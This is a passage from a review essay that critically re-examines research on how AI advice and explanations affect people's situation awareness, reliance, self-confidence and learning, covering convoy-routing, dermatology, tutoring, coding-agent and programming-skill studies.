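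The perception result might also be due to chance. The 3.75-point difference between the reason group and the reason-and-time group was significant (*p* = 0.019), but with 20 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 6.9 points. The test across all three groups was borderline (*p* = 0.056), and the reason group did not score significantly lower than the no-reason group. Some scores were negative, so wrong answers must have lost points. If a wrong answer lost as much as a right one earned, the 3.75-point difference amounts to only about two questions out of 18.

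The second experiment did not show this pattern. The perception scores were 1.60, 2.25 and 1.55, with the reason group slightly ahead this time. The results therefore don't establish that giving a reason makes people notice less.

The other two levels are a better test of the transparency model, because RoboLeader's reasons had nothing to do with dump trucks. Comprehension did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the message "Dense Fog" practically contains the answer to the comprehension question. This is probably because everyone could see the fog icon on the map. Projection scores rose with each addition to the message. The overall difference was borderline (*p* = 0.067), but the upward trend was significant (*p* = 0.041). The trend gives the model some support, although it did not recur in the second experiment either.

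### Complacency without reasons, overload with more?

Participants given no reasoning and those given the most made similar numbers of errors. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, used eye movements to investigate whether the two groups erred in the same way. They divided the screen into areas and analysed where participants looked, along with their decisions.

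Among participants who accepted bad advice, those who were overloaded would be expected to have looked at the evidence against it more than those who were complacent. The researchers concluded that participants who were given no reasons were probably complacent, while those given the most reasoning were more likely to have been overwhelmed by the amount or type of information.

If this is right, complacent users need a reason to look at the evidence, while overloaded users, who are already looking at it, need less to read or a display that is easier to interpret.

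The finding about the no-reason group is plausible, although accepting an unnecessary detour did little harm. The finding about overload is less convincing, because the second and third messages differed only by an item such as "TOR: 1 [h]", which seems too little to overwhelm anyone.

The participants' ratings don't suggest overload either. The reason-and-time group rated time pressure at 45.75 out of 100, compared with 61.75 in the reason group and 55.50 in the no-reason group. Its frustration rating was also the lowest, at 34.00, compared with 48.50 in the reason group and 49.25 in the no-reason group. These differences did not meet the researchers' stricter threshold for multiple tests, but overload would be expected to raise both ratings. The technical report describes the low time pressure as a possible sign that people had disengaged, which is closer to complacency. The eye-tracking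 data were also limited, because only 36 of the 60 participants in the technical report had a complete set.

The decision times are also inconclusive. The researchers reasoned that quick acceptance could indicate complacency. On average, people took 8.0 seconds to accept a wrong recommendation with no reason, 6.1 seconds with a reason, and 7.9 seconds with a reason and time. By this measure, the reason-only group would be the most complacent, but it accepted the fewest wrong recommendations. Only 11 people in that group accepted any, so its average is not very reliable.

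Ambiguity seems a better explanation than volume, and the researchers proposed it in the technical report. Suppose RoboLeader received a report of fog an hour ago. A participant might trust the report because it is recent, or think the fog has had time to clear. She needs to know whether the commander's message is newer, and she can't tell that from the time alone.

If participants took a recent time as a sign of reliability, the extra detail would have worked like the matching verdicts in the used-car experiment, which reassured people without good reason. This can be tested because the reports were one, four or six hours old. If recency reassured participants, wrong acceptances should be most common with the newest reports. If the extra text just overloaded them, the age of the report should make no difference.

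### Experiment 2: more information about the routes

In the second experiment, 60 other people did the same task, but the map showed possible hazards on both routes. RoboLeader's reasons were also longer and listed every hazard with a weight, such as "Potential IED (H)" for a possible roadside bomb that counted heavily and "Dense Fog (L)" for fog that counted little. The third version added a time to each item.

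The three groups accepted an average of 1.00, 0.90 and 1.50 wrong recommendations out of six. The two versions with reasons came in the same order as before, but none of the differences was significant. The groups made nearly the same number of correct decisions, averaging 13.20, 13.30 and 13.40 out of 18.

Wright and colleagues took the low number of wrong acceptances as evidence that knowing more about the task can reduce complacency even without reasons. Their averages allow another reading, because they show how often people rejected right recommendations as well:

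| | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no reason | 46% | 7% | 80% |
| Experiment 1, reason | 81% | 9% | 67% |
| Experiment 1, reason and time | 56% | 6% | 77% |
| Experiment 2, no reason | 83% | 31% | 51% |
| Experiment 2, reason | 85% | 32% | 51% |
| Experiment 2, reason and time | 75% | 26% | 58% |

When hazards were visible on both routes, participants rejected far more of both the good and the bad advice. In the no-reason groups, the gap between the rejection rates for bad and good advice grew from 39 to 52 percentage points, so the extra information helped people tell the two apart. But they also rejected nearly a third of the good advice, and their total score fell slightly. Accepting all the advice would have scored 12 out of 18, only about one less than these participants scored.

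Across both experiments, the group given a short reason and a map with hazards marked on one route did best. Its gap was 72 points, and it followed 67% of RoboLeader's advice, which matched the share that was right. The corresponding group in the second experiment made significantly fewer correct decisions (*p* = 0.003). The experiments were run separately with different people, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the second experiment's longer messages and busier map made the decision harder. Participants in the second experiment also took longer to decide, about 11 to 12.5 seconds compared with about 8 in the first.

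This experiment provides slightly more evidence of overload than the first. Participants detected 40.30 threats with the longest messages, which gave reasons and times, compared with 47.65 when messages gave only reasons (*p* = 0.052). But they again reported no more workload. Ratings of mental demand fell from 83.75 with no reasons to 76.50 with reasons and 72.25 with reasons and times, although these differences could be due to chance.

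None of the awareness scores differed significantly between versions. However, Wright's (2016) dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, also compared awareness between the two experiments. Comprehension was higher in the second experiment for people shown no reasons (14.80 versus 11.40) and for people shown reasons and times (15.20 versus 11.20), but it barely differed for people shown only reasons.

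This could mean that facts about the routes improve comprehension more than facts about the agent's reasoning do. But participants answered the comprehension question by selecting every reason that applied, and they may have had more correct answers to select when the map showed more hazards. The highest individual score was 18 in the first experiment and 25 in the second. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the scoring.

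The researchers also looked for people whom reasons might harm. Before the missions, participants completed a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation, designed to measure a tendency towards complacency. In the second experiment, participants with low complacency scores rejected more bad advice than those with high scores when they saw reasons, but not when they saw none. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this and related work, therefore suggested that reasons had harmed people prone to complacency.

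That goes further than the data. The researchers tested whether the effect of the reasons depended on the questionnaire score and found no significant interaction. One of the groups contained only five low scorers, and in the first experiment the questionnaire did not predict how much bad advice people rejected. (Whether familiarity and skill change the effect of an explanation is a separate question.)

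The researchers planned for 20 people per group to detect medium-to-large effects. They could easily have missed smaller ones, and with this many measures, a few differences would reach significance by chance. The firmest result is that wrong acceptances fell when people received a short reason. The later rise, when they also received the time, is less certain, and the perception scores are less certain still.

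### Studies in which more transparency helped

Elsewhere, showing more has usually helped. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir systematically reviewed 17 controlled experiments and found an overall trend towards better outcomes. They found promising effects on awareness and performance, without added mental workload, when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised what it did. The review is part of *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a doctoral thesis on how people might supervise ships that steer themselves.

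The results varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display. A particular design could therefore still cause harm, but the review makes the convoy results look like an exception.

The thesis also includes an experiment with 34 ship navigators who supervised a collision-avoidance system. Transparency affected their situation awareness and performance but not their mental workload. Van de Merwe concluded from the work that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe and effective supervision.

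Three studies in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* also found benefits. In one, by Selkowitz and colleagues, people watched for threats while monitoring a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its actions better when it showed its predictions as well as its aims and reasons. Also showing its uncertainty brought no further gain. Participants' perception and workload didn't change.

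In the other two studies, an agent suggested plans for several unmanned vehicles. Mercado and colleagues found that people accepted good plans and rejected bad ones most accurately when they saw all three levels of the model, without taking longer or reporting more workload. Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with slight changes. People again made the best decisions with the fullest display, but this time they took longer.

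These studies deserve some caution because the review's researchers were also developing the model. But the planning studies and the convoy experiments both measured whether people were right to accept the advice, and they reached opposite conclusions about showing the most reasoning.

### What differs between the studies

Training is the most obvious difference. The navigators already knew how to avoid a collision before they saw the system, whereas the convoy participants had about an hour and a half of instruction. A navigator can compare the system's reason with her own judgement, and she already knows what most of the information means. But training can't be the whole explanation, because the participants in the planning studies were college students, who benefited from the fullest display.

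The layout of the display may matter too. Mercado and colleagues put much of the information on the map, by changing how the vehicles looked, and found that people took no longer. Stowers and colleagues moved it to a separate area below the map and found that people took longer. The levels of transparency also differed between the two studies, so the layout may not be responsible. RoboLeader's messages appeared in a text window beside the map, which may have made them harder to combine with the hazard icons. But the short reason worked well in the same window, so the window can't explain why adding the time made things worse.

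The difference in results more likely came from the kind of information shown. In the planning studies, the highest level told people what the agent expected to happen and where it was uncertain, which directly hinted at when to doubt it. In the convoy experiments, the highest level gave a time that participants had to interpret themselves. Before designing the ship display, van de Merwe and colleagues observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what they needed to know, and five navigators took part in the design workshops. A similar process might have led RoboLeader's designers to a different message, such as "Dense fog reported 1 hour ago; commander reported it clear 20 minutes ago". This message would be longer than the version that did badly, but it would probably do better.

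The experiments also measured awareness of different things. Selkowitz and colleagues asked about the robot, whose display showed what it was doing and why. People who watched the Minecraft recordings likewise got better at answering questions about their AI teammate's rules. The convoy participants, however, had to remember passing trucks, which RoboLeader never mentioned, and the Diner's Dilemma players had to recall the habits behind a chart that showed only expected points.

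An explanation seems most likely to raise awareness of what it describes, and the model gives little reason to expect more. This may be enough for a navigator, because a system that explains how it will avoid other ships has to tell her about those ships. It may not be enough for a driver, because a fuller account of why the app chose a route could improve all her answers about the route without making her more aware of the lorry. An experimenter would have to ask about both the route and the lorry to find out.

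## Self-confidence, familiarity and skill

The ship navigators who benefited from a fuller display already knew how to avoid a collision, while the Diner's Dilemma players whose awareness fell had only said that they knew the game. Skill, self-confidence and confidence in the AI can each affect how a person uses advice in a different way, though they are easy to confuse.

### Siding with the app or with oneself

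Say a driver has to choose between the motorway and a side road, and she and her navigation app disagree. Let *s* be the share of such choices that she gets right alone, and *a* the share that the app gets right. If their errors are independent:

Chance that the app is right when they disagree = *a*(1 − *s*) / (*a*(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 − *a*))

If the app is right 80% of the time and the user is right 60% of the time, the app is right in about 73% of their disagreements, so she should usually follow it. But if she believes she is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 31%, so she overrides the app. She still thinks the app is right 80% of the time and might well say on a questionnaire that she trusts it. This may be why the Diner's Dilemma players who claimed familiarity reported more trust in the advisor but followed it less.

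More confidence in the app raises a driver's estimate of *a*, so she accepts more of its advice and sees less reason to check it. If she becomes more confident in herself, she rejects its advice more readily, but she doesn't necessarily look at the road. A driver who is sure she knows the best route may ignore both the app and the sign announcing a closure.

A driver's skill affects how often she is actually right and how useful her checks of the app's advice are. An experienced driver may be able to tell at a glance whether a queue is about to clear, so checking takes her less effort and exposes more of the app's errors. But she still has to check, and she has to know which situations her experience covers.

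### Does claimed familiarity measure overconfidence?

Overconfidence is a gap between what people think they can do and what they can do. To measure it, an experimenter needs both in the same units, and could, for example, ask players how many of the 11 quiz questions they think they got right. Schaffer and colleagues instead used players' ratings of their familiarity with three games to measure "illusory superiority", the tendency to rate oneself above other people.

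They chose this measure because hardly anyone plays the Diner's Dilemma competitively, so asking people whether they were experts would make little sense. They also argued that anyone who really knew such a game should play it better, so they took the negative correlations with quiz scores (*r* = −0.304) and good choices (−0.103) as support for their measure.

The correlations show that claimed familiarity was a poor guide to skill. But a correlation of −0.304 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in quiz scores, so plenty of players who claimed familiarity probably did well. Four of the 11 questions asked for the price or quality of a dish, which players could know only from the training rounds. A player could therefore be as familiar with trust games as she claimed and still score badly because she had skimmed the instructions. The combined familiarity score also tracked the rating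 for the public goods game, which nobody played, more closely than the rating for the Diner's Dilemma.

Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. Players rated both their familiarity and their trust by agreeing or disagreeing with positive statements on the same seven-point scale, so someone who habitually agrees would score high on both. If they also rushed, they would do badly on the quiz. The researchers removed people who gave the same answer to every question, but this catches only the most obvious cases. Asking players how familiar they were with an invented game would have caught more. None of this explains why the chart lowered awareness in the top quartile, but it makes "overconfident" a doubtful label for the people in that quartile.

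Measured expertise was much more clearly linked to awareness (β = 0.258). When the analysis accounted for expertise, claimed familiarity no longer predicted awareness by itself, only in combination with the chart.

### The Dunning-Kruger effect and its critics

Schaffer and colleagues based their interpretation on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly at a task tend to overestimate how well they did. Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported it in 1999 after testing people on logic, grammar and humour. People in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd, while the best performers slightly underestimated their standing. Kruger and Dunning argued that doing a task well and recognising good work require the same skills, so someone with poor grammar can't see her own mistakes.

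Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in 2002 that much of this pattern would appear even if low scorers had no special blindness. Imagine that everyone estimates her own percentile by the same rule, give or take some random error:

Estimate = 65 + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50)

| Quarter, by score | Average actual percentile | Average estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
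| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

This looks much like the original result. The 65 represents general self-flattery, since people on average can't be better than average. The 0.2 produces regression to the mean, because estimates follow scores only loosely and people with extreme scores therefore give less extreme estimates. Luck adds to this, because some people in the bottom quarter guessed badly and know more than their scores suggest.

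Kruger and Dunning replied that correcting for an unreliable test removed only part of the overestimation. One of their original experiments also supports them. Low scorers who received a short lesson in logic lowered their estimates of how they had done on the test they had just taken, which is hard to explain as a statistical pattern alone. In 2021, Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths compared the accounts on large samples and found that the account that best fitted the data was one where low performers were also worse at telling whether they had answered a question correctly. However, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) used methods designed to avoid the artefact and found little sign of the effect in 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) says that researchers still debate how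 to interpret and measure the effect. It is probably partly real, but a good deal of it is probably an artefact.

The dispute matters less for the Diner's Dilemma, because players who claimed to know more about the game actually knew less, whereas the low scorers in the table above overestimate themselves but still rate themselves below high scorers. Regression to the mean can weaken the correlation between claimed and actual knowledge but can't reverse it, and the Dunning-Kruger effect doesn't normally reverse it either. Something else must have contributed to the players' claims, such as careless agreement or a wish to seem qualified.

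People who really do overestimate themselves seem to go wrong in another way, by relying too little on AI advice. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) predicted in *Knowing About Knowing* that such people would rely less on an AI than people who judged themselves accurately. Koch reports that the overestimators among their 249 participants did tend to discount advice they should have accepted. This fits the low adherence of the players who claimed familiarity.

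The safest reading of the 2019 finding is therefore that explanations were associated with lower awareness among the players who claimed the most familiarity. The finding doesn't show that these players were overconfident, and the quiz scores didn't support the idea that low ability caused the harm.

### Lay people and doctors diagnosing skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Nature Medicine*) compared people who differed widely in medical knowledge. In one experiment, 623 people with no medical background judged whether marks on the skin were melanomas or harmless moles. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10 of them.

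Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. Accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
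| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation led to the largest gain and the largest loss. The loss was significantly larger than with confidence only (*p* = 0.035), although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. On these figures, a written explanation is better than a bare diagnosis if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But this calculation treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, and most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles. AI raised participants' average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but they would have reached 83.3% if they had accepted every AI diagnosis.

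Lay people also found poor explanations convincing. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, low-quality text from the language model helped participants more than low-quality heat maps or images did, so the text's fluency may have persuaded them more than its content. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the model may have made the text sound confident. More tentative wording might have misled fewer people.

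In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the condition in a photograph. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy. Written explanations helped them least, though not significantly less than the other displays. Orson Xu, the lead researcher, offers a reason in Zewe's MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, which is that clinicians compare the AI's reasoning with a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form their initial opinion.

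This is plausible, but the accuracy figures don't show that the doctors resisted bad advice. If they would have been right about 11.5% of the time on the cases the AI got wrong, they had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have deferred completely without lowering her score. The lay participants were right about 70% of the time on their own, so deferring could lower their accuracy much more.

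Because the two tasks were not comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", which the researchers defined as ending up wrong on every case that the AI got wrong. However, a person can meet this definition through lack of skill alone. With two such cases, someone who ignores the AI will get both wrong 25% of the time if their own accuracy is 50%, but only 4% of the time if it is 80%. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%).

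The comparison between displays is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned lay people to them. Differences in skill therefore can't easily explain why those shown written explanations gained more from good advice and lost more from bad advice.

### Experienced tutors who overrode good advice

Experience can also lead people to reject advice they should take. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people, some of them experienced tutors, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student correctly. The researchers' best model was right 88% of the time. People without tutoring experience followed the AI more consistently and became more accurate as a result, while experienced tutors often overrode it when it was right. People working with the AI did better than people working alone but worse than the AI by itself.

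The formula for disagreements shows how easily this can happen. A tutor who was right 80% of the time would disagree with an 88% model in about 27% of cases, and the model would be right in about 65% of those. Her experience would help only if she could recognise the other 35%, in which she was right. She might also define good praise differently from whoever set the standard, in which case some of her "errors" would be differences of opinion.

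Written explanations made participants accept more of the AI's advice, both good and bad, but highlighting parts of the text did not. Neither improved accuracy, and both slowed participants down, much as explanations did with the expert Minecraft players.

Less experienced users followed the AI more in both the tutoring and skin studies, which is sensible when the AI is usually better than they are. But neither study tested what participants had noticed about the case.

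### The survey of knowledge workers

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants gave 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. For each example, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could do the task without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate what it produced. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples.

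The table shows how the odds of reporting critical thinking changed with each extra point of confidence, with the other factors held constant. The last column applies that change to the average of 59%, as a rough guide:

| One more point of confidence in | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | 59% becomes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | 0.50 | 42% |
| One's own ability to do it | 0.26 | 1.30 | 65% |
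| One's ability to evaluate the output | 0.31 | 1.36 | 67% |

Critical thinking was associated with participants' confidence in the AI for the task at hand, but had no detectable association with their general trust in generative AI (*p* = 0.967). A person can therefore be sceptical of AI and still accept a summary without checking it because she thinks summaries are easy for it. Some participants wanted to check the output but couldn't, and 58 described obstacles such as not knowing the subject well enough.

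These findings all rest on self-reports, and a worker who is very sure of the AI may run a quick check without thinking of it as critical thinking. Checking could also affect confidence, because someone whose earlier checks kept finding no errors would have good reason both to become confident in the AI and to check less.

Self-confident workers in the survey reported more thinking, while Diner's Dilemma players who claimed to know the game became less aware of it. These results may not conflict, because the workers were rating tasks from their own jobs, where they had probably had feedback, and the players were rating their familiarity with obscure games. The outcomes also differ, since a worker can think hard about whether an email sounds right without keeping track of anything that a freeze test would measure.

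There may be no conflict even if claimed familiarity does reflect self-confidence. The players who claimed familiarity also reported more trust in the advisor, and in the survey, self-confidence and confidence in the AI had opposite associations with critical thinking. For a worker one point higher on both, the coefficients add up to −0.43, so the odds of critical thinking are about a third lower. This suggests that someone confident in both herself and the AI would check somewhat less. The survey can't show why this should happen only when the advisor displays a chart, because Lee and colleagues didn't compare AI tools with and without explanations.

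### How AI help changes people's view of themselves

Using an AI can change a person's self-confidence. Koch describes two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 participants solved logic problems like those in law school admission tests. In the first study, people with a language model scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The usual Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which the lowest scorers overestimate themselves the most, was weaker or absent.

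If this holds for other tasks, overconfidence among people with AI help won't be mainly a problem of the least skilled. Low scores will also be harder to interpret, because they may reflect the model's mistakes as much as the user's ability.

People may also pick up confidence from the AI. In an experiment by Li and colleagues that Koch summarises, participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed, even after the AI was no longer involved. Feedback on their answers reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. A driver whose app presents every route with complete certainty might come to feel surer of her own sense of direction without any more practice in finding her way.

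Explanations can also improve people's knowledge of their own abilities. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which this happened when explanations made clear how the model's reasoning differed from the user's. With written explanations, the doctors in the skin study also had a better sense of when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.494, compared with 0.084 without AI. However, they were so rarely right without AI that there was little variation in accuracy for their confidence to correlate with.

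### Experienced users of coding agents

The largest body of evidence on experienced users comes from Claude Code, a tool in which an AI agent writes and runs software on a person's instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions, using a model to rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. In 15% of novices' sessions, there was firm evidence, such as passing tests, that users had achieved what they wanted, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached that standard 4% of the time and experts 15%. Experts also delegated more, with the agent taking about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices.

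These data can't show that expertise leads users to check the agent's work, or that better checking lets skilled users hand over more of it. The model based its expertise ratings partly on what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so checking was already part of the definition of expertise.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) avoids this problem by counting how many sessions each person had completed, although that measures experience with the tool rather than skill at the task. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when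 something goes wrong.

That may be right, but an interruption isn't always a sign of watchfulness. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who approve every action also have less need to interrupt, since they can reject an action before it happens. And users who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting even if nobody's trust had changed.

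Whether experienced users are complacent depends on how many errors they let through and how much harm those errors do. These figures don't measure either. Experienced users may not have lost much by no longer approving each step, because users accepted 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That announcement said an automated check would replace most of these requests.

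## What advised users learn and remember about the task

Situation awareness is mostly knowledge that is useful for a few seconds, such as whether a lorry is in the next lane, and a driver can regain it by looking again. Knowing which roads flood after heavy rain is useful every time it rains heavily. If years of following an app have kept her from learning this, looking again won't help her when the app is wrong.

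Advice could have this effect because people tend to remember things better when they have to recall and reason with them. A driver who plans her own way to the airport each week has to remember the turns and work out which road is likely to be clear. If she follows an app, she has to do neither. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe considerable evidence that people are less likely to remember information if they can leave it to a computer while learning, partly because they put in less effort.

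An explanation might increase or reduce how much advised users learn and remember about the task. It gives them something to learn from, but it also leaves them less of the reasoning to do themselves.

### Knowledge complacency in two experiments

Rodriguez and colleagues use the term "knowledge complacency" for the harm an advisor may do to its users' knowledge of a subject. They tested people's knowledge before and after each of two tasks. One was the Diner's Dilemma, with the same 529 players as before. In the other, 526 people had 12 minutes to choose up to seven films to watch, using an ordinary film browser and an automated recommender. The film test had eight questions, such as which genre had the highest average audience rating.

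In both tasks, some versions of the advisor explained its recommendations, some gave users control over it, and some contained added errors. The researchers expected explanations to protect users' knowledge, and control and errors to increase it. In their statistical model, each change to the advisor instead went with lower knowledge afterwards:

| Change to the advisor | Effect on game knowledge | Effect on film knowledge |
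|---|---|---|
| Explanation | −0.464 (*p* = 0.015) | −0.298 (*p* = 0.088) |
| User control | −0.563 (*p* = 0.004) | −0.527 (*p* = 0.002) |
| Added error | −0.477 (*p* = 0.025) | −0.391 (*p* = 0.022) |

These effects are roughly in standard deviations, and each compares a changed advisor with a plain one that was accurate and had no explanation or controls. A negative effect means that players learned less than those with the plain advisor, not that they knew less after the game than before it. The average score rose from 73.5% to 77.3%. For example, if players with the plain advisor had gone from 8 right answers to 9, and players with the chart from 8 to 8.3, the chart would have reduced learning even though both groups improved. Everyone had an advisor, so the experiment can't show whether players would have learned more without one.

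Film knowledge fell from 45.0% to 42.5%, or about a fifth of a question. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the recommender gave people a skewed picture. A horror fan who saw mostly horror films in her recommendations, for example, might wrongly conclude that horror was the highest-rated genre. Lack of practice is an unlikely reason for the drop, because people don't forget much about films in 12 minutes.

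"Complacency" is a questionable name for these results because the researchers measured what people knew and didn't show that those who learned less had also checked less.

### Why the plain advisor did best

In the model, the chart and sliders together lowered game knowledge by 0.459. Their separate effects in the table sum to −1.027, but an interaction term of +0.568 for having both partly offsets them. Sliders alone lowered game knowledge by slightly more, 0.563, so adding the chart to an advisor that already had sliders did no harm in the model.

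The same subtraction gives the effect of adding an explanation to each version of the advisor:

| Explanation added to | Game knowledge | Film knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advisor | −0.464 | −0.298 |
| Advisor with user control | +0.104 | +0.251 |
| Advisor with errors | −0.137 | +0.203 |
| Advisor with both | −0.069 | +0.038 |
| Average | −0.14 | +0.05 |

Explanations lowered later knowledge mainly when the advisor was otherwise plain and accurate. Averaged over all versions, the effect was small in the game and about zero for films.

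In the game, every other version of the advisor came out between 0.46 and 0.61 below the plain one. This could be luck, because only 42 players had the plain advisor. If they happened to learn unusually well, all three changes would look harmful, and combining them would seem to do little further damage. But the plain advisor also came first in the film study, which makes luck less likely.

Rodriguez and colleagues point out that the plain advisor in the game soon settled on the best dish and stayed with it, so players could learn from its steady advice. The error-prone advisor's recommendations kept changing, and the chart and sliders made the changes more noticeable.

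James Schaffer offers two other reasons in his dissertation on the same players, *A Quantitative Investigation into the Design Trade-offs in Decision Support Systems* (Schaffer, 2016). The first is that players who saw explanations may have over-trusted the advisor and relied on it without engaging with the game. The second is that a simpler panel left players more attention for working out the game. The first reason is hard to reconcile with his finding that players who more often followed the advice learned more. However, these players also knew more at the start, so they may just have been better at the game.

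An earlier experiment suggests that the recommendation matters. The version with both sliders and a chart was nearly identical to the calculator in the team's 2018 paper, which found that people learned about the same amount with every display. But that calculator didn't recommend a dish, and the researchers presented it as a tool, not an AI adviser. Either difference could explain why people learned less with the later version, although the two experiments also had different comparison groups.

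### Explanations with and without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested more directly whether a recommendation stops people from learning from an explanation. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or protein. They answered three questions about each of eight nutrition facts. The first tested whether they already knew the fact, the second came with some form of help from a simulated AI that was always right, and the third tested whether they had learned the fact.

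The researchers measured learning as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who goes from 60% to 70% gains 10 of the 40 available points and scores 0.25. For comparison, all participants also answered some questions without help and were told only whether their answers were correct.

| What the AI showed | Participants | Improvement with help | Learning afterwards | Learning without AI help |
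|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| The same, after the participant's own first choice | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

All three designs improved people's choices while the help was on the screen, but only the explanation without a recommendation led to significantly more learning than no help. Participants who read only that avocados are a significant source of fat had to find the avocado and draw their own conclusion. They could skip that step when the AI also named the right meal.

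Making people choose first didn't produce learning either, which surprised the researchers. They suggest participants may have accepted or rejected the AI's answer without combining its reason with what they knew.

Research on navigation gave Gajos and Mamykina the idea of withholding the recommendation. Dey and colleagues had compared a map that marked people's location with one that also had arrows showing them where to turn. People found their way equally well with both, but learned significantly more without the arrows.

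The nutrition results are fairly convincing, though the three designs were tested in separate experiments. The first experiment used mostly unpaid volunteers and the third mostly paid workers, but a replication of the third with only volunteers gave the same results. A more serious difference is that a green arrow pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design and to the right answer in the others, which may have led more people there to read the explanation. The third question also came in the same short session, so nobody knows how long the learning lasted.

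None of these experiments included a recommendation without an explanation, so they don't confirm that explanations are worse for learning than plain advice. They do show that a useful explanation may teach people nothing when it appears beside the answer, as it did in the Diner's Dilemma.

### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who had to learn something to do the task. They recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution.

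Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010), or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic's summary of the study reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, so they practised the skill that the questions tested. Programmers also need that skill to notice when an AI's code is wrong.

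What people learned was closely related to how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. The 12 people who asked about concepts, or asked for explanations along with code, averaged roughly 70% on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI. The 12 who came to rely on the assistant to write or repair their code averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more interested in learning Trio.

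### Does the loss last, and does it always occur?

Shen and Tamkin tested people straight after the task, as did Rodriguez and colleagues. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, waited longer. They had 55 computer science students write three short programs with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search, then asked about the programs immediately and again after 48 hours:

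| | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programs | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

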